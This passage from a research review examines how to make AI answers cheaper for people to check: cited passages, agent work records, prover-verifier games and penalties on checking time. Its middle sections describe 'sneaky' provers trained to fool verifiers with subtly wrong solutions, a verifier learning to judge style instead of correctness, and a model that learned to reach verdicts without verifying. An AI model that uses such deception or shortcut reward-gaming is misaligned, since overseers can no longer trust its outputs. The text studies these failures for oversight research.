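Two older experiments changed how the model writes so that the support comes with the text. In *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023), a model summarised a basketball game from a table of statistics, but wrote a reference to a table cell in place of each number. Software then filled in the values, and readers could hover over a number to see which cell it came from.

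Sixty annotators each judged four summaries, two with these links and two without. Each summary had a 50% chance of containing an error, which the researchers made by swapping one reference for another whose value differed by no more than two. Annotators took 1.98 minutes per summary with the links and 2.50 without, about 20% less, and found the errors equally often. They earned a bonus for each correct judgment, which gave them a reason to keep checking.

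The links help with errors in the numbers but not in the words around them. In one of the paper's sample summaries, written without links, GPT-4 wrote that Atlanta kept its lead throughout the game, but the quarter scores put Orlando ahead 45 to 42 at half-time. Linking every number in that summary to its cell would not have shown the mistake, because the false statement contains no number.

Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute First, then Generate*, did something similar for prose. Their system selects short passages from the source documents and then writes each sentence from them, so a reader can see exactly which passages each sentence is based on. Annotators judged whether the citations fully supported each text, for this system and for an earlier method whose sentences cite whole documents. For summaries of several documents, this took 22 seconds with the selected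 passages and 47 with whole documents. For answers to questions, it took 35 seconds with passages and 59 with whole documents.

Checking time did not fall in proportion to citation length. For the summaries, the cited text per sentence shrank from about 844 tokens to 75, and checking time fell by 53%. For the answers, it shrank from about 2,153 tokens to 48, and checking time fell by only 41%. Presumably, part of checking is understanding the sentence and comparing it with the evidence, which shorter citations don't remove.

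Slobodkin and colleagues planted no errors, so we can't tell from their experiment whether annotators missed more with the shorter citations. With selected passages, annotators found full support for a smaller share of sentences in summaries (79.9% against 89.3%) but a larger share in answers (94.4% against 87.6%). Of 109 sentences that annotators judged unsupported, about 42% had partial support, and the missing details were often in the same source sentence or the one next to it. A reader could have found them by looking just beyond the highlighted passage, but that would have added to the 22 seconds.

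### The working record of a coding agent

Support can also show how an answer was produced. When an AI agent writes code, it usually leaves a record of its messages, the commands it ran and their results, including failed attempts. Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory*, tested whether this record helps a reviewer. Their reviewers were AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, so the results are at most a hint about how human raters would behave.

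The agents reviewed 339 solutions to 113 programming tasks. To identify the faults the agents could find, the researchers had a model compare each solution with a reference solution and comment on its faults, which produced 882 comments. On 100 pull requests that people had reviewed, the same procedure recovered about 81% of the human comments.

Reviewers who saw only the code found 23.0% of the known faults. Giving them the complete record raised this to 25.9% on average, but it helped in only four of six combinations of coding agent and review tool, and the reviewers read only about a tenth of it. Reviewers who received a shorter version, with only the user's request and the agent's own messages, found 29.0%.

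In the best method, the reviewer first turned the record into specific questions to test, each tied to an event in it, and found 30.4% of the known faults. The advantage was much larger for the 51 faults that explained why a solution had failed its task. The reviewer found 40.4% of these with this method, compared with 30.8% using the messages alone and 22.9% using the code alone.

An agent's record of its work can show a reviewer what to check. In one case, an agent gave a software library a new way to convert data and stated in its messages that developers' custom conversion functions would still work. The reviewer tested that statement and found that the new code skipped those functions.

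Extra support made these reviews slower, though. Averaging the median times for the six combinations gives about 2.1 minutes for the code alone, 2.3 with the messages and 4.8 with the list of questions. At 0.2 points per minute, the list would lower the answer's score by about half a point more than the code alone. Yet the two-minute review of the code alone missed more than three-quarters of the known faults, so its verdict was hardly well founded. A developer who based the charge on those two minutes would be confusing the effort reviewers made with the effort needed to check the code, and would train agents to withhold a record that helps reviewers find faults.

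Some of the improvement may have come from knowing what the agent was supposed to build. The record included the user's request, but the reviewers who saw only the code got no description of the task. Luo and colleagues also didn't measure false alarms, so it is unclear how many mistaken comments a programmer would have to read along with the useful ones.

The table shows speed and error detection for the timed experiments. The percentages for Irons and colleagues are the estimates above, and the times for Luo and colleagues are the averaged medians.

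| Support | Compared with | Time per check | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three retrieved passages (Irons and colleagues) | Full article | 33 seconds, down from 46 | About 81%, up from 74% |
| AI explanation (Irons and colleagues) | Full article | 25 seconds, down from 46 | About 41%, down from 74% |
| Numbers linked to data (Hennigen and colleagues) | Same kind of text without links | 1.98 minutes, down from 2.50 | No difference |
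| Selected passages, summaries (Slobodkin and colleagues) | Whole documents | 22 seconds, down from 47 | Not measured |
| Selected passages, answers (Slobodkin and colleagues) | Whole documents | 35 seconds, down from 59 | Not measured |
| Agent's messages, AI reviewers (Luo and colleagues) | Code alone | 2.3 minutes, up from 2.1 | 29%, up from 23% |
| Questions from the full record, AI reviewers (Luo and colleagues) | Code alone | 4.8 minutes, up from 2.1 | 30%, up from 23% |

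### What a quotation leaves unchecked

Passages do well in the table, and a quotation is the shortest kind of passage, but a rater who relies on one has to know that it is genuine. Software can do much of this checking. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling*, built a writing assistant that compared each quotation with its source and underlined it in green for a strong match, yellow for a partial match and red for a weak one. Of 1,340 quotations, 84 were yellow or red, and the researchers confirmed that 79 of these were wrong: 37 were fabricated, 36 misattributed and six paraphrased. They did not check the green ones, so the number of bad quotations that the software missed is unknown.

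Xu and colleagues also had 26 creative professionals use the assistant with and without the underlines. With the underlines, participants hovered over citations about six times as often and trusted the system more, but they did not find checking any easier. The increase in hovering is hard to interpret because 95% of the hovers were on the underlines, which the other version did not have. The study didn't measure how many errors people caught or how long each check took.

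Automatic matching could still save raters time. In the earlier example with four quoted claims, reliable matching would let the rater skip checking the wording and finish in four minutes instead of eight.

A quotation may match its source and still not prove the claim. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) prompted 14 models, without training them to quote, to answer 222 synthetic questions about heart disease and diabetes from four medical guidelines and attach a word-for-word quotation to every claim. They counted how many claims had a quotation that matched the source, and how many of those quotations supported every part of the claim. A language model judged whether the quotations supported the claim, seeing only the question, the claim and its quotations. Two of the researchers labelled 70 cases and agreed with this judge about as well as they agreed with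 each other.

Claude Opus 5 attached genuine quotations to 98.0% of its claims, but they fully supported only 37.1%. For GPT-5.4 the figures were 98.3% and 75.6%, and the best model overall, GPT-5 mini, reached 78.3% full support. Of the 401 cited claims that Claude Opus 5's quotations did not fully support, 347 included details missing from the quotation. For example, one answer recommended low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy, but its quotation covered only the aspirin, the dose and the purpose, not the week. Of the rest, 40 overstated the strength of a recommendation, nine applied a recommendation to too broad a group and five presented an association as a cause.

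The evidence usually existed, since the share of claims with full support rose to 85.1% when Zhang and colleagues had the judge search the sections that Claude Opus 5 had read. Explicitly telling the models that the quotations must cover every point also helped most of them, though a gap remained.

Nobody timed people checking these answers, but the earlier step times suggest roughly one minute for a claim that its quotation covers and 3.5 minutes for one that requires going to the source. At those rates, a careful rater would need about 2.6 minutes per claim for Claude Opus 5 and 1.6 for GPT-5.4. A rater who stopped at the quotation would need one minute for either, and might approve the twelfth week without seeing any evidence for it. A charge therefore rewards fuller quotations only if it is based on the careful rater's time.

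Even a quotation that covers the whole claim can mislead without its context. Suppose an answer says that a drug lowers the risk of stroke and quotes a sentence that supports this, but the next sentence in the paper limits the finding to patients over 75. A rater who sees only the quotation has no reason to object. Showing the surrounding paragraph would reveal the restriction and might add half a minute of reading, far less than the two minutes it takes to find a passage in the earlier example. It would not help if the restriction appeared ten pages later, in the paper's list of limitations.

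A quotation also doesn't show whether its source is good. Zhang and colleagues point out that a guideline may be out of date, so a claim it fully supports can still be wrong. Their own four guidelines dated from 2019 to 2026. Judging a source can take more expertise than comparing a claim with a sentence. A lay rater can confirm a quotation from a drug trial, but may need a pharmacologist to tell whether the trial was large enough or well run. If the developer sends quoted answers to lay raters because they seem easy to check, the charge falls, but no one examines the quality of the source.

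Omitted evidence is the hardest problem to spot. If one trial found that a drug prevents strokes and four others found that it does not, an answer that quotes only the first looks the same as it would if all five agreed. Irons and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people worked faster from extracted passages than from full texts but missed more of the important information, even within the documents they had been given. A rater would have to search the literature to find the other trials, and the quotation would save little of that time.

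How useful a quotation is therefore depends on what the rater has to establish. It can settle whether a particular trial reported fewer strokes, but not whether the drug prevents them. In the experiments with passages and data links, people judged only whether a text agreed with the sources in front of them, so the time savings apply to checking what a source reports.

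## What happened when models were trained to be easy to check?

No published training run appears to penalize a language model for measured human effort, but two projects come close. One includes people's success at catching errors in the training reward. The other measures how long people work on an answer, but doesn't use that time in reinforcement learning. Most other attempts to train for easy checking replace the human rater with a smaller model.

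### Rewards built on human checking

*More Powerful, Less Verifiable?* (2026) deals with models that answer questions about images. It starts from 2,728 examples in which people's judgements separate obvious false statements from elusive ones. Its training method, DAPO-V, maximises correctness while keeping a measure of risk within a budget. A wrong answer loses more reward on questions where human checkers were less accurate, and the method adjusts this penalty when the model exceeds the budget.

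This applies the budget design's adjustable λ to people's mistakes instead of their minutes. If people miss 10% of the wrong answers to one question and 60% of the wrong answers to another, a penalty proportional to the share they miss would be six times as large for a wrong answer to the second question. In a blinded study, people seemed to find the trained model's remaining false statements easier to check.

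The penalty accounts for the risk that people accept a wrong answer, which a checking charge does not. But it doesn't account for checking effort, so a correct answer is not penalized even if it takes twelve minutes to check. A developer could use both. The penalty's weight depends on the question, so the model has a strong incentive to be right where people check badly, but no direct incentive to word a given answer more clearly.

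Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming*, measured human time. GPT-4 wrote programs for difficult contest problems, and a language model then split each program into smaller functions with a description of what each one was for. Programmers repaired the programs, and the researchers gave each split version an "assistive value":

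assistive value = ∫₀ᵀ (share of tests the program passes after t minutes of repair) dt

Suppose a session lasts an hour and a program passes half its tests until the programmer fixes it. If the fix takes 12 minutes, the assistive value is 12 × 0.5 + 48 = 54. If it takes 40 minutes, the value is 40 × 0.5 + 20 = 40. This is the same as starting at 60 and subtracting half a point per minute of repair, so assistive value works like a penalty for each minute of repair, equal to the share of tests still failing. Once the program passes every test, the penalty is zero, even if the programmer spends the rest of the hour confirming that the program is correct.

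The researchers put five contrasting pairs of split programs, with the programmers' comments, into the prompts of models that criticised, rewrote and ranked new versions. They then tested the method on 30 problems that GPT-4's own programs had failed. Non-experts fully repaired 63.3% of the programs with the improved versions, compared with 30.0% with the originals. Experts repaired 90%, compared with 56.7%. With the improved versions, non-experts took 12 minutes instead of 40 to reach an average of 68% of tests passed.

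When people compared two versions without repairing either, they picked the one with the higher assistive value 49.5% of the time, no better than chance. This is another reason to base a charge on timed work rather than raters' impressions. GPT-4 picked the version with the higher assistive value 66.7% of the time without examples and 78.1% with them, which suggests that a predictor can learn something useful from a handful of timed cases.

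Nobody has trained a model against that predictor, however. Wen and colleagues taught a smaller model to imitate the best versions and left reinforcement learning to later work. They also didn't test programs chosen for errors that people tend to overlook, where a tidy layout might do harm.

### How a prover-verifier game works

The other line of research began without human participants. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) borrowed an idea from the theory of computation, in which a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a limited but trustworthy verifier. In the paper, both are neural networks. The verifier is trained to answer a yes-or-no question correctly, while the prover is trained to get a "yes" whatever the truth is. The prover therefore helps the verifier when the right answer is "yes" and deceives it when the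 right answer is "no".

A good outcome is a verifier that is both complete and sound. It is complete if some prover can always convince it when the right answer is "yes", and sound if no prover can convince it when the right answer is "no". Completeness alone is easy to get, because a verifier that accepts everything is complete.

Whether training reaches this outcome depends on who commits to a strategy first. If the prover goes first and the verifier adapts, the prover does better by sending uninformative messages, which Anil and colleagues call flooding the zone. The prover's loss is −log of the probability that the verifier gives to "yes". If half the right answers are "yes" and the messages reveal nothing, the verifier's best estimate is 50%, and the prover's average loss is 0.69. If the messages let the verifier become 99% sure of the right answer, the prover's loss is 0.01 when that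 answer is "yes" and 4.6 when it is "no", for an average of 2.3.

If the verifier chooses its rule first and the questions come afterwards, the prover will exploit any loose rule. The verifier therefore gains by choosing a rule that only a genuine proof can satisfy, and the prover's best response is to supply genuine proofs. Anil and colleagues prove that every equilibrium of this version, meaning a point where neither side gains by changing, is complete and sound. When both sides choose at once, there is still an equilibrium with a good rule, but there is also one in which the verifier ignores the prover.

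One experiment trained a prover and a verifier on a visual search task. The prover received a small image of red and blue squares and gave the verifier a location to check for a blue plus sign. The verifier could examine only part of the image. When there was no blue plus, the prover sent it to the most plus-like patch, and the verifier learned to reject that. To test whether the verifier could be fooled, the researchers froze it and kept training the prover against it. The verifier's precision, the share of its "yes" answers that were right, stayed at 1.0. Precision fell to zero for a verifier that had trained only with a cooperative prover.

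These were toy tasks, but both findings are relevant to charging for checking effort. A developer should decide what an adequate check involves before training starts, because raters who adapt their standard to whatever the model writes are like the verifier that goes second. Testing a checking rule only on honest answers also gives little evidence of how well it will work once a model gains by getting around it.

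### Helpful and sneaky solutions

Three years later, *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applied the game to language models at OpenAI. The provers, from the GPT-4 family, wrote solutions to grade-school math problems with known answers. The verifier, a much smaller model from the same family, scored how likely each solution was to be correct.

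The researchers adapted the two properties to solutions. Completeness means the helpful prover's solutions are correct and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means the verifier rejects every wrong solution that any prover of the same kind could write. Neural networks can't meet either condition perfectly, so the researchers looked for a helpful prover whose solutions were usually correct and accepted, and a verifier that was hard for provers with limited training to fool.

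In each round, the verifier first trains on equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, using the comparison formula from reward modelling to learn to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. The prover then trains against the frozen verifier on a separate set of problems. Its prompt randomly assigns it either a helpful role, in which it should write a correct solution that convinces the verifier, or a sneaky role, in which it should write a convincing solution with a subtle flaw that changes the answer. The new solutions are added to the verifier's training data, and both models return to their starting weights before the next round.

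The reward uses V′, the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for a batch of solutions to the same problem. For the helpful prover it is

The value is −1 if V′ is zero or below. If V′ is above zero, the value is V′ when the answer is correct and −V′ when it is wrong.

The sneaky prover gets the same reward with "correct" and "wrong" exchanged. The helpful prover gains 1.5 points for a correct solution with a V′ of 1.5 and loses 1.5 for an equally convincing wrong one. But it loses 1 point for a correct solution with a V′ of −0.2 and only 0.3 for a wrong one with a V′ of 0.3. This reward intentionally departs from the theory behind the game, in which any solution that fits the prover's role should earn more than any that doesn't.

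Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that follows the rule more closely, which gives V for a solution that fits the prover's role and −2 for any other, but it worked less well. They suspect that the helpful and sneaky provers quickly settled into different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without checking the mathematics. A tiny model trained to identify which role had produced a solution was almost perfect at the end of the first round under either reward. By the last round it did no better than chance under the first reward but still succeeded under the stricter one.

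The stricter reward has the same structure as a charge on correct answers only. Its problem arose because two roles were competing, which doesn't happen under a plain charge, so the result isn't evidence against that design. The result does show that a model trained to judge correctness can learn to judge style instead when the two are correlated in its training data, and a predictor of checking effort could make the same mistake.

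The errors also became better hidden over the rounds. An early sneaky solution to a problem about lemonade rambled about the meaning of the word "lemonade". A later one, about paint, was orderly but gave 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so its answer was four gallons instead of three. By GPT-4's ratings of short portions of the solutions, the average portion became sounder over the rounds while the worst stayed bad. A developer could plant hidden errors like these in a timing test.

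### What people could check in 45 seconds

Kirchner and colleagues then gave solutions to 75 people, who had 45 seconds to judge whether each one was valid. They could not use a calculator, scratch paper or the internet, and if time ran out they guessed from what they had read. They were paid for completing tasks, regardless of accuracy. The researchers balanced correct and incorrect solutions, left out problems for which the model's samples were all right or all wrong, dropped four people who did no better than chance, and collected 15,983 judgements.

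A comparison prover trained only to get the right answer became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer as it solved each problem in several ways, and late in training they were largely unintelligible even when the answer was correct. People could reliably tell the starting model's correct solutions from its incorrect ones. With the correctness-only model's solutions, they were less accurate and took longer to reach a correct verdict. Their accuracy fell most on problems that the model couldn't reliably solve, where checking matters most.

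People judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and quickly in later rounds of the prover-verifier game. By the end, its solutions were about as easy to judge as the starting model's, although the prover solved many more problems.

The time limit applied only in the test and did not affect the reward. During training, only the small verifier judged whether a solution was easy to check. The researchers were surprised that the solutions also became easier for people to check. This is the best evidence so far that training models to be easy to check can save human time without letting more errors through. But it saved at most a few seconds per solution, and the solutions were self-contained arithmetic that people could check without opening a source.

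The correctness-only result also means that a charge with λ = 0 isn't neutral. Lee and colleagues' model became more concise under the same kind of training, whereas this one kept writing until it hit the length limit.

In an earlier pilot, ten people with a one-minute limit became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions as its training went on. The paper's abstract reports this finding, which would suggest that tricks that fool a small model also fool people. However, the participants saw the rounds in order over about a month, and Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot potentially flawed because learning or fatigue may have affected the results. Subtler errors and tired raters would both make judgments worse from one round to the next, so the pilot can't separate the two explanations.

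The pilot was also the only human test of a third reward, which the prover earned by convincing the verifier, whether or not the answer was right. This reward is the closest to ordinary RLHF. The verifiers became harder to exploit over repeated rounds, but people's accuracy did not change significantly.

Studies of legibility don't all measure the same thing. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) contrasts Kirchner and colleagues' definition, which depends on whether a weak verifier can catch bad answers, with one based on whether a person can read and follow the reasoning. It also warns that reasoning can be coherent from one step to the next and still skip a step that only a stronger model can fill in. A rater might follow such a text quickly and easily without being able to tell whether it is right. A charge for checking effort is therefore safer to test against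 the definition based on catching errors.

### How strong the verifier should be

The size of the verifier made a large difference. Kirchner and colleagues measured size by the computation used in a model's initial training. Verifiers between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's size gave similar results. With a verifier a ten-thousandth of the prover's size, training became unstable and the prover wrote repetitive nonsense. With a verifier as large as the prover, the prover solved problems well but its solutions were hard to read, and the verifier didn't become more robust from round to round.

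The researchers can't rule out that very small and very large verifiers would have worked with better settings, but they suggest why both might fail. A very small verifier may be unable to check the solutions at all, while a very large one resembles the prover so closely that the prover can easily anticipate its mistakes.

Within the workable range, larger verifiers were harder to fool. The researchers trained new sneaky provers against frozen verifiers and counted the training steps each needed to find an exploit. After the first round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps against a verifier 1/100 the size of the prover. A verifier 1/1,000 the size of the prover remained vulnerable to two of the three kinds of attack until the fifth round.

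This suggests a problem with using the best available AI checker to estimate human effort. A checker as capable as the writer may check a dense proof easily and assign it a small charge, while a person could spend half an hour on it. A weaker checker is more likely to struggle where a person does, but it is also easier to fool. The experiments found a workable range of checker strength for one kind of arithmetic problem, but they measured it in computing power, which has no obvious equivalent in the skill of a lay rater or a pharmacologist.

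### The legibility tax

The helpful prover never became as accurate as the model trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy the legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put accuracy at about 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the model trained only for correctness.

A checking charge would not normally justify such a large drop in accuracy. With the earlier scores of 8 points for a correct answer and 2 for a wrong one, a drop from 80% to 60% accuracy lowers the average score from 6.8 to 5.6. At a charge of 0.2 points per minute, the checkable model would have to save six minutes per answer to make up the difference. The people in these tests had 45 seconds, so it could save at most 0.15 points. Even if checking became instant, λ would have to be 1.6 points per minute to make up the difference.

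So a moderate, explicit charge for checking effort would probably have kept training close to the more accurate, less readable model. Whether that is the right outcome depends on whether people catch the wrong answers. If they can't spot the 20% of solutions that the accurate model gets wrong, but catch most of the 40% that the other model gets wrong, the less accurate model may be safer to use. Measuring only the minutes saved misses this difference, so a separate penalty for false acceptance or a required rate of catching errors is also needed.

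The loss of accuracy may also be smaller than it looks. The prover worked out its answer and presented it in the same text, so the pressure to be readable also affected its reasoning. Kirchner and colleagues suggest training one model to reason accurately and another to turn the result into a proof that people can follow. They also favor this separation for safety, because pressure on a model's reasoning may encourage it to hide its intentions.

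Wen and colleagues had run into a smaller version of the same problem. When they prompted GPT-4 to write contest programs split into functions, the share of tests passed fell from 41.5% to 37.4%. So they had it write an ordinary program first and then split it, rejecting any version whose output on the tests differed from the original's.

### A solver and a translator

Kim and Lee's game separates finding the right answer from making the solution easy to check. They first train a solver to get the right answer, then freeze it. A second model, the translator, rewrites the solver's solution so that a smaller verifier can check it. The translator is faithful if its version ends with the same answer as the solver's, right or wrong. A sneaky translator is given the true answer and has to argue convincingly for a different one.

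Kim and Lee change the definition of completeness accordingly. Kirchner and colleagues require the prover to be correct on every problem, but a model can fail some problems and still give checkable proofs on the others, so Kim and Lee require only that the verifier accept the proofs whose answers are correct. They prove that the equilibria of the new game, in which the verifier moves first, are exactly the cases where the translator is faithful and its proofs are checkable.

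In training, the translator receives a reward of −2 if it changes the solver's answer or if its proof's verifier score is no higher than the average for its group. Otherwise, its reward is the proof's normalised verifier score if the solver was right, and the negative of that score if the solver was wrong. The translator therefore can't gain reward by making the solver's mistakes look persuasive.

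The experiment used small, older models. A 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 served as solver and translator, and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model served as verifier. On 1,024 grade-school problems, the solver got 57.0% right, and 56.9% of the translated solutions were right. The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time. A single prover trained on both goals at once, using Kirchner and colleagues' approach, got 22.3% right.

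Kim and Lee note that the 34.6-point gap may overstate the legibility tax that the separation removes. Their single prover had to write its proof without reasoning privately first, while the translator started from a finished solution. Some of the gap may therefore come from the missing reasoning and not from the conflict between being right and being readable. A fair test would let the single prover think first, which they leave to future work.

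The study also didn't test the translations on people. Over the two rounds, the translated solutions generally became shorter and more structured, and the verifier became harder to fool, but neither change shows that a person could catch more errors in the solutions. The claim that the tax has gone therefore rests only on the accuracy figures.

Even so, the design could remove the flat charge's incentive to give careless, quickly refuted answers to hard questions. The developer would charge only the translator for checking time, and would penalize it for changing the solver's answer by more than it could gain from a shorter check. The solver would still be rewarded for being right, and the charge would affect only how the answer is presented. This requires a quick way to tell whether two texts give the same answer. Software can compare two numbers, but comparing two literature reviews could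 take as much effort as checking one of them.

The separation also limits what the rater learns, because the translated proof shows why the answer holds but not how the solver reached it. That is enough to judge a mathematical result, but it helps less when a rater wants to know whether a model searched the literature fairly before reaching a conclusion.

### Models trained to quote

*Teaching Language Models to Support Answers with Verified Quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, trained on human preferences to answer questions with a supporting quotation from a document. People rated its answers as high quality for 80% of a selection of factual questions and 67% of a selection that asked for longer explanations. When the model declined to answer the third of questions where its confidence was lowest, these figures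 rose to 90% and 80%.

GopherCite's training resembles the charge because raters considered the support for each answer, but it didn't penalize answers for the time raters spent on that support. An answer with a short, decisive quotation and one with a long, rambling quotation could do equally well if a rater found both convincing. The researchers also warn that a claim can be supported by evidence and still be false, which they saw on a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions.

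Quote-Tuning, the method in *Verifiable by Design* (Zhang, Marone and colleagues, 2024), uses software instead of a rater to score answers. The software measures how much of an answer matches trusted documents from the model's original training data word for word. The researchers use that measure to pick the better of two answers and train the model on the pairs. The method increased verbatim quoting by up to 130% compared with the untuned models while maintaining answer quality.

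Such a reward is easy to compute and hard to dispute, since a passage either appears in the collection or doesn't. But it rewards quotations regardless of how much checking effort they save, so it would treat Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 almost the same in the medical test described earlier. A charge of 0.2 points per minute of a careful rater's time would put Claude Opus 5 about 0.2 points behind GPT-5.4 on every claim, because its quotations left more for the rater to look up.

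## Does the charge change what answers contain?

A charge for checking time also affects which claims a model makes, because a claim it leaves out takes no time to check. The effect is easiest to see if a rater's score is simply the sum of what each claim is worth. If claim i is worth v_i points and takes t_i minutes to check, then

reward = sum over claims of (v_i − λ × t_i).

Adding a claim raises the reward only if

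value ÷ minutes of checking > λ.

Suppose someone asks whether a drug would suit them, and a full answer makes three claims. The claim that the drug lowers blood pressure is worth 5 points and takes 2 minutes to check. The usual dose is worth 2 points and takes 1 minute. A warning that the drug is dangerous for people with a rare kidney condition is worth 1.5 points and takes 10 minutes, because the evidence is scattered across case reports. At λ = 0.2 points per minute, the first two claims add 4.6 and 1.8 points to the reward, but the warning subtracts 0.5 because it is worth only 0.15 points per minute of checking. The full answer therefore earns 5.9 points, and the answer without the warning earns 6.4.

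Without the charge, the full answer would score 1.5 points higher than the shorter one, and training with β at 1 would multiply the odds of the full answer over the shorter one by about 4.5. With the charge, training instead multiplies the odds of the shorter answer over the full one by about 1.6.

The rater need not have undervalued the warning. If one reader in a thousand has the condition, and the warning is worth 1,500 points to that reader, its average value is 1.5 points. But the charge doesn't average the checking time in the same way. A rater has to check every claim, but a reader with healthy kidneys can skip this one. Across all readers, checking it takes an average of 10 ÷ 1,000 = 0.01 minutes, plus a few seconds to read it. A charge based on readers' time would be only about 0.01 to 0.02 points, and the warning would stay in. Rater time is a real expense for the developer, but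 for claims that concern few people it greatly overstates the burden on readers.

The model can also keep the warning by supporting it better. At this λ, including a claim worth 1.5 points raises the score if the check takes less than 7.5 minutes, so quotations that cut the time to five minutes would turn a loss of 0.5 points into a gain of 0.5. The charge is meant to encourage this. But a short, decisive quotation may not exist, and the model can always leave the claim out instead.

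Real answers are less simple than this. With the step times used earlier, a claim from a new paper takes 3.5 minutes to check, while a second claim from the same passage takes only one. To be worth including, the first has to add more than 0.7 points and the second more than 0.2, so the charge favours drawing several claims from one source. The value of a caveat also depends on what the rater knows. A pharmacologist might mark down an answer without the kidney warning by far more than 1.5 points. A lay rater who has never heard of the condition won't mark it down at all, so including the warning wouldn't raise the model's score even when λ is zero.

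### What answers would probably lose

The charge is most likely to remove caveats. Many apply to few people, which lowers their average value, and the evidence for them is often thin or scattered, which makes them slow to check.

The charge would probably also change which sources the model cites. Suppose the best evidence for a claim is a trial report in Japanese that takes a rater 12 minutes to check, while an English web page that makes the same claim on weaker evidence takes two minutes. Citing the page lowers the charge by two points, so the model would cite it unless raters scored the answer with better evidence more than two points higher. Paywalled papers and printed books would be at a similar disadvantage.

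When a user asks about an obscure disease, the charge doesn't steer the model away from it, because every answer is slow to check. But when someone asks what might be making them tired, the model chooses which causes to discuss, and the charge may favor those that are easier to check. Health service websites cover iron deficiency, for example, but may not cover a rare hormonal disorder.

Answers might also become narrower. A rater can confirm in a minute that one trial found fewer strokes, but might need 40 minutes to establish that the drug prevents strokes, so the broader claim would lose 8 points. The charge therefore pushes a model to report single sources rather than draw conclusions from many. If a hundred readers then spend 15 minutes each comparing the trials, they use 1,500 minutes in total, while the developer records a saving of 39. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*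 (2026), a study of training AI agents for customer support, describes the same problem, in which a customer who gets a correct but incomplete answer still has to go to a human operator.

### Paying for what is easy to measure

Economists have studied a similar problem in the workplace. Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) begins with a dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, but opponents argued for a fixed wage because they expected teachers to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication in favour of the basic skills the tests measured.

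In the model, a worker divides effort between tasks, and an employer pays a fixed amount plus a rate for each unit of measured performance. Suppose the employer can measure only the first of two tasks. If the measurement is precise, or the worker doesn't mind uncertain pay, the best rate simplifies to

rate for task 1 = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ ÷ C₂₂).

B₁ and B₂ are the benefits of a little more effort on each task. The C terms describe how the worker's effort costs interact, and their ratio is how much effort on task 2 each extra unit on task 1 displaces. Suppose B₁ is 3, B₂ is 4, and each extra hour on basic skills (task 1) takes half an hour from other teaching (task 2). The best rate is then 3 − 4 × 0.5 = 1. If each extra hour takes a whole hour from other teaching, the best rate is −1, and the employer would do better to discourage the measured task.

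Suppose a minute of rater time is worth w points to the developer, and saving one more minute removes u points' worth of content whose absence raters don't notice. By the same reasoning, the best λ is w − u. If w is 0.2 and u is 0.05, the developer should charge 0.15 points per minute. If u is above w, any charge does harm. Nobody seems to know u for a real model, and it probably varies a lot between subjects.

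Holmstrom and Milgrom also use the model to explain why home remodelling contracts rarely include incentives for finishing on time, although delays are common and disruptive, while contracts for commercial buildings often do. They argue that commercial buyers can specify and monitor quality, but a homeowner can't easily measure courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice. They prove that if the unmeasured work is vital, so that the job is worth nothing without it, the best contract of this kind pays a fixed wage with no incentive. A checking charge resembles a bonus for finishing early, and a literature review is probably more like home remodelling than commercial construction, because much of its quality is hard to measure.

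The result depends on assumptions that only partly carry over to language models. A builder's attention is limited, so an hour spent on speed can't be spent on detail. A model doesn't get tired, and under a flat charge each claim only has to be worth the charge for checking it. Claims compete when the developer caps average checking time, because a claim that is slow to check uses minutes that could have gone to checking others.

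Holmstrom and Milgrom's worker also enjoys a certain amount of work and doesn't care how it is divided, so a fixed wage gets some of everything, and even a tiny bonus for one task draws all the effort to it. Somewhat similarly, a language model has learned from human writing to include caveats, and it keeps much of that habit when training is light. Unlike the worker, though, it responds gradually to a small charge. The half-point advantage of leaving out the kidney warning multiplies the odds of leaving it out by 1.6 when β is 1, but by about 148 when β is 10. A small charge with light training may therefore be better than no charge, even for answers where a fixed wage would be best according to the proof.

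There is also no real equivalent of the fixed wage, because even with λ at zero, the rater's score still rewards what raters notice over what they don't.

### What training experiments have found

These distortions are predictions from a formula and from a theory about workers. The closest experimental evidence comes from training that rewarded something other than low checking time.

*Veri-R1* (2025) trained models to verify claims by finding evidence. A version with no reward for choosing the right evidence got better at choosing it for about 40 training steps and then got worse. Another version lacked a term meant to stop the model from being rewarded for reaching the right verdict by a shortcut. The share of the relevant evidence that one model covered then fell sharply after 60 steps, and the researchers concluded that it had learned to judge claims without fully verifying them. Neither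 version had a checking charge, so supporting evidence can shrink under ordinary training if the reward doesn't protect it. A charge would make this more likely whenever less evidence also meant less to read.

Two results described earlier suggest that a charge can change what answers contain. A discount on the length of whole responses led Ayoub and colleagues' model to drop formatting and digits, and the acceptance predictor for code suggestions often ranked a single token above the full solution.

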